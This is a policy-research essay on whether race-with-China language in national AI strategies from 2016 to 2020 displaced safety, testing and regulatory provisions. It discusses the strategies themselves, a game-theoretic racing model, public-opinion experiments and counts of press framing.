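# Race Language in National AI Strategies, 2016–2020, and What It Displaced

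## National AI strategies, race language and what counts as displacement

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out aims and measures for developing, using and governing artificial intelligence across a country. Almost none existed in 2016, but dozens of governments had published one by the end of 2020. Many of these strategies presented AI as an international race, with leaders, laggards and a prize for the winner. Critics of this language worry that a government that believes it is in a race will drop safety rules, testing and regulation to go faster. It is hard to establish whether this happened between 2016 and 2020, because a strategy can lack a safety rule for many reasons unrelated to racing.

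The worry persists in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which treats the race with China as a central American argument against regulation. Its main example is Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a Senate hearing that he wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The American government's AI plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the AI Race", as the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* points out. Cruz states the trade-off between racing and regulation openly, but readers of a national strategy usually have to infer it from what the drafters included, how they justified it and what they left out.

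### What a strategy is and who writes one

Definitions of a national AI strategy differ mainly in breadth. *Building an AI World* (Kung 2020), a survey for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, counts only documents that give a government an overarching framework for AI policy, and excludes AI passages in wider plans for innovation or digital technology. It sorts their contents into eight areas: research, talent, skills, industrial policy, ethics, data and digital infrastructure, AI in government, and inclusion. Safety has no area of its own. Plans for ethical standards and research on explainable systems fall under ethics, while test environments and open datasets fall under data and digital infrastructure.

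National AI strategies are written mostly by civil servants in economic and technical ministries. In *An overview of national AI strategies and policies*, written for the OECD, Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) found that three kinds of ministry most often lead the work: communications and information technology, economics or finance, and education, science and innovation. Governments tend to begin with a report, roadmap or white paper that sets the high-level goals, then consult expert groups and hold workshops. This division of labour matters for safety because an economics ministry has reason to write about competitiveness whether or not it sees itself as in a race, and it may have no authority over the rules for medical devices or cars.

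A strategy announces what a government intends to do. It does not create enforceable duties or release money, so ministries need a statute, a regulation or a spending decision to carry it out. Of the sixteen strategies that appeared between November 2018 and January 2020, Kung could give no funding figure for eight, including the American and Russian ones. The others ranged from Malta's €6 million for a few measures to the European Union's plan, with at least €1 billion a year for AI research and at least €4.9 billion for everything else. Argentina created a national plan in 2019, but according to the OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), it still awaited implementation and the science ministry was asking for a line in the budget law. The distinction is less clear in some cases. The United States, for example, launched its American AI Initiative through an executive order, which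 directs federal agencies but puts no duty on companies.

Much of a strategy is aspiration, so the useful unit of analysis is the provision, meaning a concrete commitment such as a rule, test, standard, budget line, deadline or responsible body. A promise that the transport ministry will publish a test standard for driverless buses by a given June is a provision, but "AI should be safe" is not.

### The strategies from October 2016 to December 2020

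CIFAR, which runs Canada's national AI strategy, calls it the world's first. But five months before its release, the Obama White House released two reports on the same day, one on AI policy in general and one on federal research. They are a sensible starting point, though neither fits Kung's definition neatly.

| Date | Issuer | Document |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | United States | *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* |
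| March 2017 | Canada | *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, with C$125 million, chiefly for research and training |
| March 2017 | Japan | *Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy*, a roadmap for research and industry |
| July 2017 | China | *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, the State Council's plan to 2030 |
| March 2018 | France | *AI for Humanity*, President Macron's programme |
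| April 2018 | United Kingdom | *AI Sector Deal*, an agreement between government and industry |
| April 2018 | European Commission | *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy communication |
| June 2018 | India | *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a discussion paper from the government's think tank |
| November 2018 | Germany | *AI Made in Germany* |
| December 2018 | European Union | *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, which urged member states to adopt strategies of their own |
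| February 2019 | United States | American AI Initiative |
| April 2019 | European Union | *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from an expert group |
| May 2019 | OECD | *Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, which its member governments adopted |
| June 2019 | China | *Governance Principles for the New Generation AI* |
| October 2019 | Netherlands, Russia | *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence*; *National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* |
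| January 2020 | Norway | *The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* |
| January 2020 | United States | Draft guidance to agencies on regulating AI applications (final version in November) |
| February 2020 | European Commission | *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, with options for regulation |
| December 2020 | Spain | National AI strategy |

Counts of countries with national AI strategies vary by source. *G20 AI Strategies* (2019), from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, counted twelve G20 members with strategies by August 2019, including Canada. The figure commonly used for the start of 2020 is the OECD's 50, though it seems to be a few months older. It comes from the OECD's *Report Launch* notice for a primer on AI in the public sector, and it covers countries that had either launched or planned a strategy, counting the European Union as one of the 50. Kung's total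 is close to this, with 28 strategies published and 18 in preparation at the end of January 2020, or 46 in all.

By mid-2020 the counts no longer agree. The Living Library's summary of an OECD report gives 60 countries with a strategy in place by then, while *National Artificial Intelligence Strategies and Human Rights* (2020), dated June of that year, gives a little over 25 states and regional organisations. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap. An earlier OECD survey separated targeted AI strategies from AI measures inside broader plans, and put Denmark, Japan and Korea in the second group. Kung lists all three as having strategies, with Denmark's dating from March 2019. Sources also date the same strategy differently. Galindo and colleagues date Finland's to 2017, while Kung uses the date of the final version, June 2019.

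Which documents count as strategies matters because a researcher who collects sixty may well include digital plans with a few pages on AI, where nobody would expect a testing rule.

### Four kinds of rivalry behind one word

Race language is wording that presents AI development as a contest between countries, with leaders, laggards or winners. Researchers who code or count such wording usually call it the competition frame. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines the problem and makes certain solutions seem to fit. The word "race" covers at least four activities, which do not all work against safety rules in the same way.

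In the strict sense, an arms race is a military build-up in which rival states expand their capability in response to each other. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject the label for AI competition as a whole. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or telecommunications (Bennett School, 2026) than a warhead. Hatz adds that a wider technology race can still contain an arms race in military applications. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025) goes further, describing several overlapping competitions in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare rather than a single race.

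*Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter, *Geopolitics*, 2025) argues that most of what the strategies discuss is better described as rivalry in innovation. A German summary, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025), sets out the argument, which compares the kinds of race on four dimensions. *AI for border control* (Schmid and Mahlberg, 2025) names these in English as pay-off structure, actor networks, motivation and the social construction of technology.

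The pay-off structure is whether one side's gain is the other's loss. In an arms race, one side gains at the other's expense or both lose, while in innovation both can gain from shared research and common standards. Actor networks are about who competes. In an arms race, states compete as single units, whereas AI is developed by networks of firms, universities and governments that cross borders. States in an arms race are motivated by security, but they pursue AI for wealth and status as well. The social construction of technology is the meaning people give to a technology. In an arms race, AI would have to be understood as a weapon, but governments mostly present it as a key technology for the economy and society.

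The four authors use the term "geopolitical innovation race" for competition for technological supremacy that goes on alongside cooperation. They add "geopolitical" because "innovation race", a term from economics, leaves out power politics. In 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU, they found that drafters wavered between zero-sum and positive-sum reasoning and only occasionally portrayed AI as a weapon. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), a notice from Schmid and Reuter's research group, describes "a middle ground" where chances for transnational cooperation exist but governments rarely use them.

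The distinction is a good one, with two limits. The evidence comes from three large powers, so it is a poor guide to countries such as Norway or Malta, and it includes papers from 2021, outside the period covered here. Schmid and colleagues' warning that arms-race talk favours speed over safety and ethics also repeats an earlier argument by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh; they did not measure this effect in the 34 papers. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, deny that there is a classic arms race but still find clear competition.

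Companies race too, even without help from states. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) start from large firms' incentive to invest in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, if the winner may take the whole market. They see a danger that such a contest will produce a system worse for human safety. People easily confuse this commercial race with the national one. In *Narratives of Tech Wars*, Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann (2023) observe that people often treat private industries as little more than extensions of their governments, so one company's lead is seen as its country's lead.

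Governments also compete to write the rules. Lambach and colleagues count standard-setting among the prizes of the "tech war", together with market share and technological leadership. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, describe the EU as more of a bystander to the race between the United States and China, but one that wants to lead on international norms and standards. This complicates the question of displacement, because a government that wants to be first with rules has a competitive reason to write them, so its race language could go together with more regulation. Counting the word "race" would not distinguish that government from one that wants to be first with drones.

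### Omission, subordination and non-delivery

Displacement is the loss or weakening of a safety, testing or regulatory provision because of race language. It can take three forms, which a single hypothetical example can illustrate. A country's health ministry wants an independent laboratory to test diagnostic software before hospitals buy it.

*Omission* means that the provision is missing from the published strategy. The draft strategy includes the laboratory, but the prime minister's office then adds an opening chapter on the global race, deletes the laboratory on the grounds that it would slow domestic firms, and publishes the rest.

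In *subordination*, the strategy keeps the provision only as a means to competitiveness. The laboratory stays in the text, but its stated purpose is now to help exporters win foreign customers, and the economics minister may waive any test that would delay a launch.

*Non-delivery* means that the government promises the provision but does not carry it out. The strategy includes the laboratory, with a budget and an opening date. Two years later the government moves the money to a computing centre to avoid falling behind its neighbours, and the laboratory never opens.

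Omission is the easiest form of displacement to spot, but also the easiest to misread, because a government may have put the provision in another document. China issued its governance principles two years after its development plan, and the EU published its ethics guidelines separately from its Coordinated Plan, so someone who read only the main documents would underestimate what both produced. Both sets of principles are non-binding, but that is a separate complaint. Subordination takes more judgement to identify. Building trust so that people buy a product is an ordinary reason for testing it, and a test meant to help exports may be just as strict as one meant to protect patients. Subordination counts as displacement when the competitive purpose weakens the provision, as the minister's waiver does.

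### The missing comparison

The "because" in the definition is hard to establish. A missing provision shows displacement only if the same government would have included it in a strategy written without race language. Researchers cannot observe that strategy, so they need a stand-in for it.

For example, suppose ten strategies lean heavily on race language and only two of them commit to independent testing. If only two of ten strategies that barely mention a race make that commitment, race language seems to explain none of the eight omissions. If six do, race language becomes a serious candidate for explaining the gap of four.

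National AI strategies may well have given safety little attention even without race language. When the OECD collected policies from G20 members and guests in 2020, it found that few focused mainly on robustness, security and safety, or on accountability, compared with inclusive growth or human-centred values. This evidence is weak, since governments chose the examples themselves and could offer only a couple for each question. Still, it is a reason not to attribute every thin safety chapter to race language.

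Earlier drafts are the closest stand-in for the strategy a country would have written without race language, because the country, the ministry and often the drafters stay the same. Histories of successive policy documents supply these drafts, along with earlier published versions of the same policy. Italy and Poland put draft strategies out for public consultation in 2019, and the draft and final texts of the American guidance on regulation appeared within a single year. A provision that is missing from the later text has been lost, but race language may not be the cause, since lobbying, a change of government or a lawyer's objection can also remove a paragraph. The case for displacement is strong when the later text, or a record of the drafting, gives the race as the reason.

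Researchers can compare countries through content analysis, coding passages into categories and counting them, or with statistical topic models, which group words that tend to occur together and estimate each group's share of a document. Scoring can separate concrete provisions from statements of good intent. Kung, for example, gives each strategy a score from 0 to 5 in each policy area. A strategy gets 1 if it merely recognises the area's importance, 2 or 3 if it sets broad goals, and 4 or 5 if it includes specific measures and perhaps money.

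But the countries have to be comparable, and strategies can differ simply because they were published at different times. Kung found that many early strategies, such as those of Canada, Japan and Singapore, concentrated on research, talent and industry, while later ones tended to cover most of the eight areas, possibly because the EU had given its members a common framework. Much of the difference between Canada's 2017 strategy and Norway's 2020 strategy may come from the ethics guidelines that accumulated in between. With only 28 strategies, it is hard to control for date, wealth, region and type of government together. The strategies are also not independent of one another, because governments frequently watch and react to what others are doing when they write AI policy, as Lambach and colleagues note.

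Experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. A researcher randomly assigns people to read a text with race language or the same text without it, then compares their choices to measure the effect of the wording. However, people in a study may not behave like a ministry that negotiates a text for a year. In formal theory, a modeller changes the intensity of competition, holds everything else fixed and works out what happens to safety. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about what the competitors want.

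Close reading, also called discourse analysis, allows comparison only when it covers several texts side by side. It is still the best method for detecting subordination, because that form of displacement lies in the reasons a text gives for a provision, which a count of provisions would miss. Counts of press coverage can show when newspapers took up race language, but not what happened to a safety rule. The press is a possible source of the language if newspapers took it up before drafters did, and an unlikely one if they took it up afterwards.

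Showing that a government failed to deliver on its strategy requires evidence from after publication, such as budgets, audits and what happened to promised bodies. In 2020, Kung still listed how far governments had followed through as an open question. A later joint audit of countries including Estonia, France and Poland, published by the National Audit Office of Lithuania, found that governments carry out strategies more effectively when it is clear who is responsible for them and ministries coordinate. This suggests a rival explanation to displacement, that some promises fail because nobody in particular was responsible for them. Before calling an unbuilt testing laboratory displaced, a researcher would want to know whether the same government delivered its computing centre on time.

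## How race language could push out safety, and experiments on its effects

Blaming race language for a country's failure to build a testing laboratory requires a plausible explanation of how the language could have that effect. The argument that race language favours speed over safety goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), a five-page conference paper. The two Cambridge researchers wrote it in November 2017, four months after China published its AI development plan, and shared a best paper award for it.

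### The narrative and the race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat the race narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risk. They thought the narrative had some basis, because research groups in industry were competing for a limited pool of talented people and China had just announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. The dangers they name include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict.

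Race language and actual competition are separate possible causes of cuts to safety work. If foreign firms are winning the hospital contracts, an economics minister may cut the health ministry's testing laboratory out of commercial worry, regardless of any race language in the foreword. If no foreign firm is close to entering the market, and the minister cuts the laboratory because a speechwriter's line about falling behind has persuaded the cabinet, the race language caused the cut.

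The United States and China are poor places to test whether race language displaced safety, because real rivalry and talk of rivalry grew together there. A small country with no prospect of leading the world in AI is probably a better case. If its strategy is full of race language and short on safety rules, real competition for first place cannot be the reason. The comparison is still imperfect, because small countries do compete for investment and researchers.

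Talk of a race can also help start one. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank on security policy, published a warning that the perception of a race would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that this was a greater danger to each country than falling behind. A simple mathematical model describes such reactions between rivals.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. It was a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest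 score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters in the race. The smaller *µ* is, the more a team gains by skimping on precautions, and at low values skimping can decide the race.

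The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the chance of success is the same either way and only the identity of the winner changes. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs a slightly higher risk of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain, *se*/*µ*, equals the cost, 1/*n*. That gives

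*s* = *µ* / (*en*), and so a risk of disaster of 1 − *µ* / (*en*),

as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. If it is larger, every team chooses complete safety.

When *µ* = 1, two teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the risk rises to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and cuts it to 60% for five.

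Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting the same numbers into all three formulas gives these risks of disaster, with *µ* = 1 throughout:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
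| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The percentages are not forecasts, since they depend on an arbitrary choice of *µ*, but in every row the risk is higher when teams have information about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, so a team with a narrow lead takes very few precautions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects, each of which lowers either enmity or the number of teams.

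Later work replaces the teams with states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models great powers that may deploy a technology before learning to manage its risks. The outcome in this model also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If hostility is only moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up.

These results are not evidence about the effects of race language. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have capabilities and preferences, but the model includes no newspapers, ministers or strategy documents. Linking race language to danger requires a further assumption, most naturally that the language raises enmity. If a prime minister's foreword convinced officials that a rival's success would be a national catastrophe, and so moved *e* from 0.5 to 1, the two-team risk in the first column would rise from zero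 to 50%. But if a long military rivalry had already pushed *e* to 1, the foreword would change nothing. Race language might also persuade people that cutting corners would make them much faster, or that they have more rivals than they do. The model shows the consequences of such beliefs but does not explain where they come from.

The model also describes a ministry's situation rather badly. In the model, each team chooses its own precautions and no one can impose a minimum. A national government can set a minimum for every firm on its territory, which removes the domestic part of the race and leaves only the foreign part. The model also assumes that the prize is a single, transformative invention that only one team can make first, whereas in 2018 governments were mostly promising better hospitals, factories and transport. That is closer to Schmid and colleagues' "innovation race", a low-enmity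 case in which the model gives much less reason for alarm.

### Attention, handicap and emergency

Race language in a national AI strategy can keep a country from having a safety rule only if it changes what officials do. It might do this in at least three ways, each of which would leave different traces in the strategy.

The least dramatic way this could happen is that race language uses up attention. A drafting team has limited time, and a minister can make only a few headline announcements. If the opening question is how to catch up, working groups will mostly propose talent, data and money, and a testing rule can disappear without anyone arguing against it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Computer Weekly's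 *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar complaint from contributors to a Cambridge essay collection, who think the framing can narrow political choices and become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

The evidence for this is mostly testimony. Transformer reports an anecdote from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was at a meeting in Shanghai when the American AI plan came out in 2025. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single remark, but it suggests that race language in one country's strategy may weaken safety rules in another, which a reader of that strategy alone would not see. Attention is also not strictly fixed, since a government can publish a longer strategy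 or a second document. If race language does push out safety by taking up attention, strategies would typically omit safety without giving a reason, and ordinary neglect would look the same.

Race language can also present regulation, otherwise a normal duty of the state, as a handicap that only one competitor carries. In 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release, said that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces this use of the US–China race to the mid-2010s and attributes it mainly to people with industry motives. This way of displacing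 safety is easier to detect than lost attention, because somebody has to state the trade-off, and drafting records or lobbying letters may preserve the statement.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, gives the most developed recent account of the handicap argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He asks whether this sacrifice benefits even a government that accepts the race metaphor, leaving aside whether the metaphor is a good one. He argues that the belief rests on three promises: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater national security.

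Abiri rejects all three. On the lead, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. On innovation, he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he cites for this is on environmental regulation, which one review found generally had small effects on competitiveness. On security, he thinks deregulation exposes every country to the same dangers: AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and then AI that nobody can control.

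His point about the lead gives a government a strong reason not to make the sacrifice, but it does not show that the temptation goes away. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the runner-up is close. On that model, a gap that falls from nine per cent to two is a reason to expect more corner-cutting. The environmental comparison is suggestive, but limiting car exhaust and testing a general-purpose model before release are quite different burdens.

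Timing is a bigger problem in applying Abiri's argument to the strategies of 2016 to 2020. He dates the worldwide embrace of the Regulation Sacrifice to 2022 and after, although he cites earlier scholarship on the same habit of argument. Zuckerberg's testimony shows that a company was making this case in 2018, but not that the people who wrote the strategies had accepted it. Even in 2025 such arguments did not always succeed. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters called necessary to avoid losing to China, but Congress did not enact it.

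Third, race language may turn AI into a matter of national security, which then overrides the usual scrutiny. Scholars of international relations use the term securitisation for when leaders present an issue as a threat to the nation, making ordinary procedure seem dispensable. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that securitisation largely drives the cold-war story about AI. In a blunt recent example quoted by Lawfare, US Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt more AI and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

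Security concerns can tighten safety standards, as they helped to do in the nuclear industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI technologists for invoking the nuclear age to stress how dangerous AI is, then using the supposed arms race to discard the risk thresholds established in that era. In a strategy, using security to loosen standards would most likely take the form of subordination, with a test kept in the text next to a waiver for urgent cases. This is also more likely in a defence ministry's document than in the civilian ministries' papers that make up most of the strategies.

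Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which criticizes a narrower idea than race talk in general: the belief that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the winner could dominate everyone else for good. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), he says the strong version of this scenario depends on several assumptions, including that AI speeds up AI research and that the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He grants that this might plausibly happen.

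In Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, it is a fiction that both governments are already racing towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. According to a Transformer article that grew out of his joint research, China's AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI blueprint, mentions neither, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that the story could make itself true. If Washington drops safeguards to beat a rival that was not racing, the rival may start.

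Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a good but not conclusive case that the all-or-nothing version of the AI race with China is a fiction. China's latest five-year plan includes exploring paths to general AI, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly want to build it. The case also applies only partly to the earlier strategies. China's 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030, so a European ministry that wrote in 2018 of strong competition from China had a basis for saying so.

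### When rivalry favours safety

The argument so far assumes that safety precautions slow a team down and that the fastest team wins. Armstrong and colleagues make this assumption when they subtract *s*, a team's level of safety, from its score. If customers refused to buy systems they did not trust, safety would instead add to the score, and competition would push teams to take more precautions. Whether race language threatens a testing rule therefore depends partly on whether the drafters think safety hurts or helps a competitor.

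Governments had some reason to believe that safety standards could make their countries more competitive. Hospitals cannot easily tell good diagnostic software from bad, and an independent certificate solves that problem for both them and honest sellers. If foreign hospitals recognise a country's certificate, that country has an export advantage. Martha Lane Fox, the British internet entrepreneur, gives the example of aviation, where common safety standards helped the industry grow. The same logic can lead governments to race to regulate, each hoping that others will have to adopt its rules.

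Security rivalry can also enlarge the state's role. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) links the race narrative to demands for subsidies, tariffs and systematic attempts to block China's digital capabilities. Race language also helped to justify the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, a heavy form of regulation that began in October 2022. A government that regards a model as a strategic asset may also want to inspect it before a company releases it.

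The trust argument is weakest when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A hospital will pay for software that does not miss tumours because it is responsible for its patients' diagnoses. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a product that is less likely to help a stranger write malware or to destabilise a border. If rivalry protects only the provisions that help sell products, strategies with a lot of race language should keep product standards and certification but neglect misuse, military systems and cross-border risks. This prediction is more specific than the claim that races are bad for safety, and a researcher could test it by coding each type of provision separately.

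### Experiments with race messages

Counts of tweets about AI by members of Congress and the public can show that two themes rise or fall together, but only the experiments isolate the effect of the wording.

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report on American attitudes, contains the most relevant survey experiment. According to the report's *Executive summary*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, the polling firm YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people between 6 and 14 June 2018. This was in the middle of the period when governments were publishing their first strategies.

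The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on the experiment, gives the wording. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed "an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for uses such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave everyone else one of three short news articles:

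- The pro-nationalist article said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The article on the risks of an arms race said that the contest could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "one common humanity" article gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

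Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The mention of safety standards makes the second statement the closest thing in the experiment to a safety provision.

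Most of the articles had little effect. The exception was the article on the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. That figure appears to describe a fall in the level of agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. The pro-nationalist article, which is closest to the language of a competitive strategy, had no comparable effect.

Respondents did not treat cooperation and more military investment as opposites either. The correlation between the two answers was close to zero (−0.05), and 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* breaks the correlation down by group. It was strongest, though still weak, at −0.12 among people who had read about the risks of an arms race. Between 12% and 14% of each group answered "don't know" or skipped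 a question. This share did not differ reliably between the groups, so differences in non-response do not explain the results.

The experiment cannot show that race language does no harm, because everyone, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning, and both statements mentioned it again. Zhang and Dafoe measured the effect of an extra argument on people who had already read about the race, and the opening prompt may have had its effect before the articles appeared. The groups were also fairly small, at about 500 people each if they were equal in size, so a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would probably have gone unnoticed.

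The same survey also asked whether AI and robots need careful management, and 82% of Americans agreed. Zhang and Dafoe randomly varied the name of the technology in this question ("AI", "robots" or both), which made no difference. If they had shown half the sample the arms-race prompt before asking it, they would have measured the effect of race language on support for oversight. In a further random comparison, each respondent rated the AI research of either the United States or China. About 46% rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52% said the same of China's. The public therefore already partly believed that America was behind, which may be another reason why a message about staying ahead had so little effect.

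Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment on American state legislators, described in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Working with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, they emailed 7,355 legislators and recorded whether they engaged with the material. They randomly varied whether the email offered a story, expert information or only a plain description of the organisation, and whether it presented AI as a matter of ethics or of economic and technological competition. Their main finding was that stories and expert information each raised engagement by around 30% over the plain message.

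The experiment has a considerable advantage over a public survey because its subjects were real policymakers dealing with their ordinary email. However, it measured attention. Attention matters for the first route above, since an email that nobody opens cannot put anything on an agenda, but a click does not show which policy the reader wants. A legislator who follows a link about competition may be looking for reasons to block a testing bill or to write one. State legislators also decide individually, in public and with elections to think about, unlike the civil servants who draft a national strategy.

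Two more recent polls address the trade-off directly, though neither is a randomised experiment. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans think it extremely or very important that their country leads the world in developing AI. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question presented it as possibly giving up the American lead to China.

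These polls are evidence against the idea that voters force governments to choose speed over safety, at least in the United States in 2026. They are weaker evidence about the officials who draft AI strategies. A voter answering a pollster sees both sides of the trade-off in one sentence and gives up nothing by choosing safety. An official in an economics ministry may never see the trade-off in writing, and is more likely to be blamed for missing a growth target than for omitting a safety test that nobody proposed.

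## Race language in the press and in industry reports

Officials who began drafting an AI strategy in 2017 had probably already come across the idea of an international race in newspapers, consultants' reports or speeches. Comparing dates helps to show whether the strategies took their race language from these sources, but a ministry may adopt a phrase for its own reasons years after a newspaper prints it.

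### Two counts of the competition frame

The main evidence on the press comes from *Mainframes* (2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Andrew Imbrie and three colleagues searched more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI, published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. They looked for language that framed AI as a competition, whether between companies or governments. They also recorded whether each writer or speaker used this frame to explain the state of the world, to motivate a change, or to criticise the frame itself.

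Most uses of race language were explanations, but the motivational ones, in which someone cites the race to urge action, matter more here. In the United States, these came most often from the tech sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. This list probably leans towards defence, since motivational uses were more common in Defense One, which runs opinion pieces, than in Reuters.

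The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021), which trained a text classifier on CSET's hand-coded articles, gives their totals by outlet: 249 of 3,496 AI articles in Reuters, 43 of 537 in Defense One and one of 55 in *Foreign Affairs*. That makes 293 articles in eight years, so the 2015 peak may rest on a small number.

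For *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched the LexisNexis database of news articles, covering 7.9 million that American sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They compared the use of four frames: competition, "Killer Robots" (autonomous weapons as a threat to humanity), "World Without Work" (AI as a replacement for human labour) and "Economic Gold Rush" (AI as a source of enormous wealth). The competition frame was the most common, with 1,702 uses, against 688 for World Without Work, 670 for Economic Gold Rush and 480 for Killer Robots. More than 95% of the AI articles used none of the four, and many of these were financial reporting or product announcements.

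As in *Mainframes*, the competition frame's share peaked in 2015, fell, and then levelled out. The number of uses kept rising, and 728 of the 1,702 came in 2020. That was 1.3% of the year's AI articles, which implies about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, nearly half the nine-year total. The rate for the eight earlier years combined was about 1.4%, so almost all of the increase in race articles by 2020 came from the growth of AI coverage. An official who read the news would have seen many more race headlines in 2020 than in 2015, but also many more AI articles on other themes.

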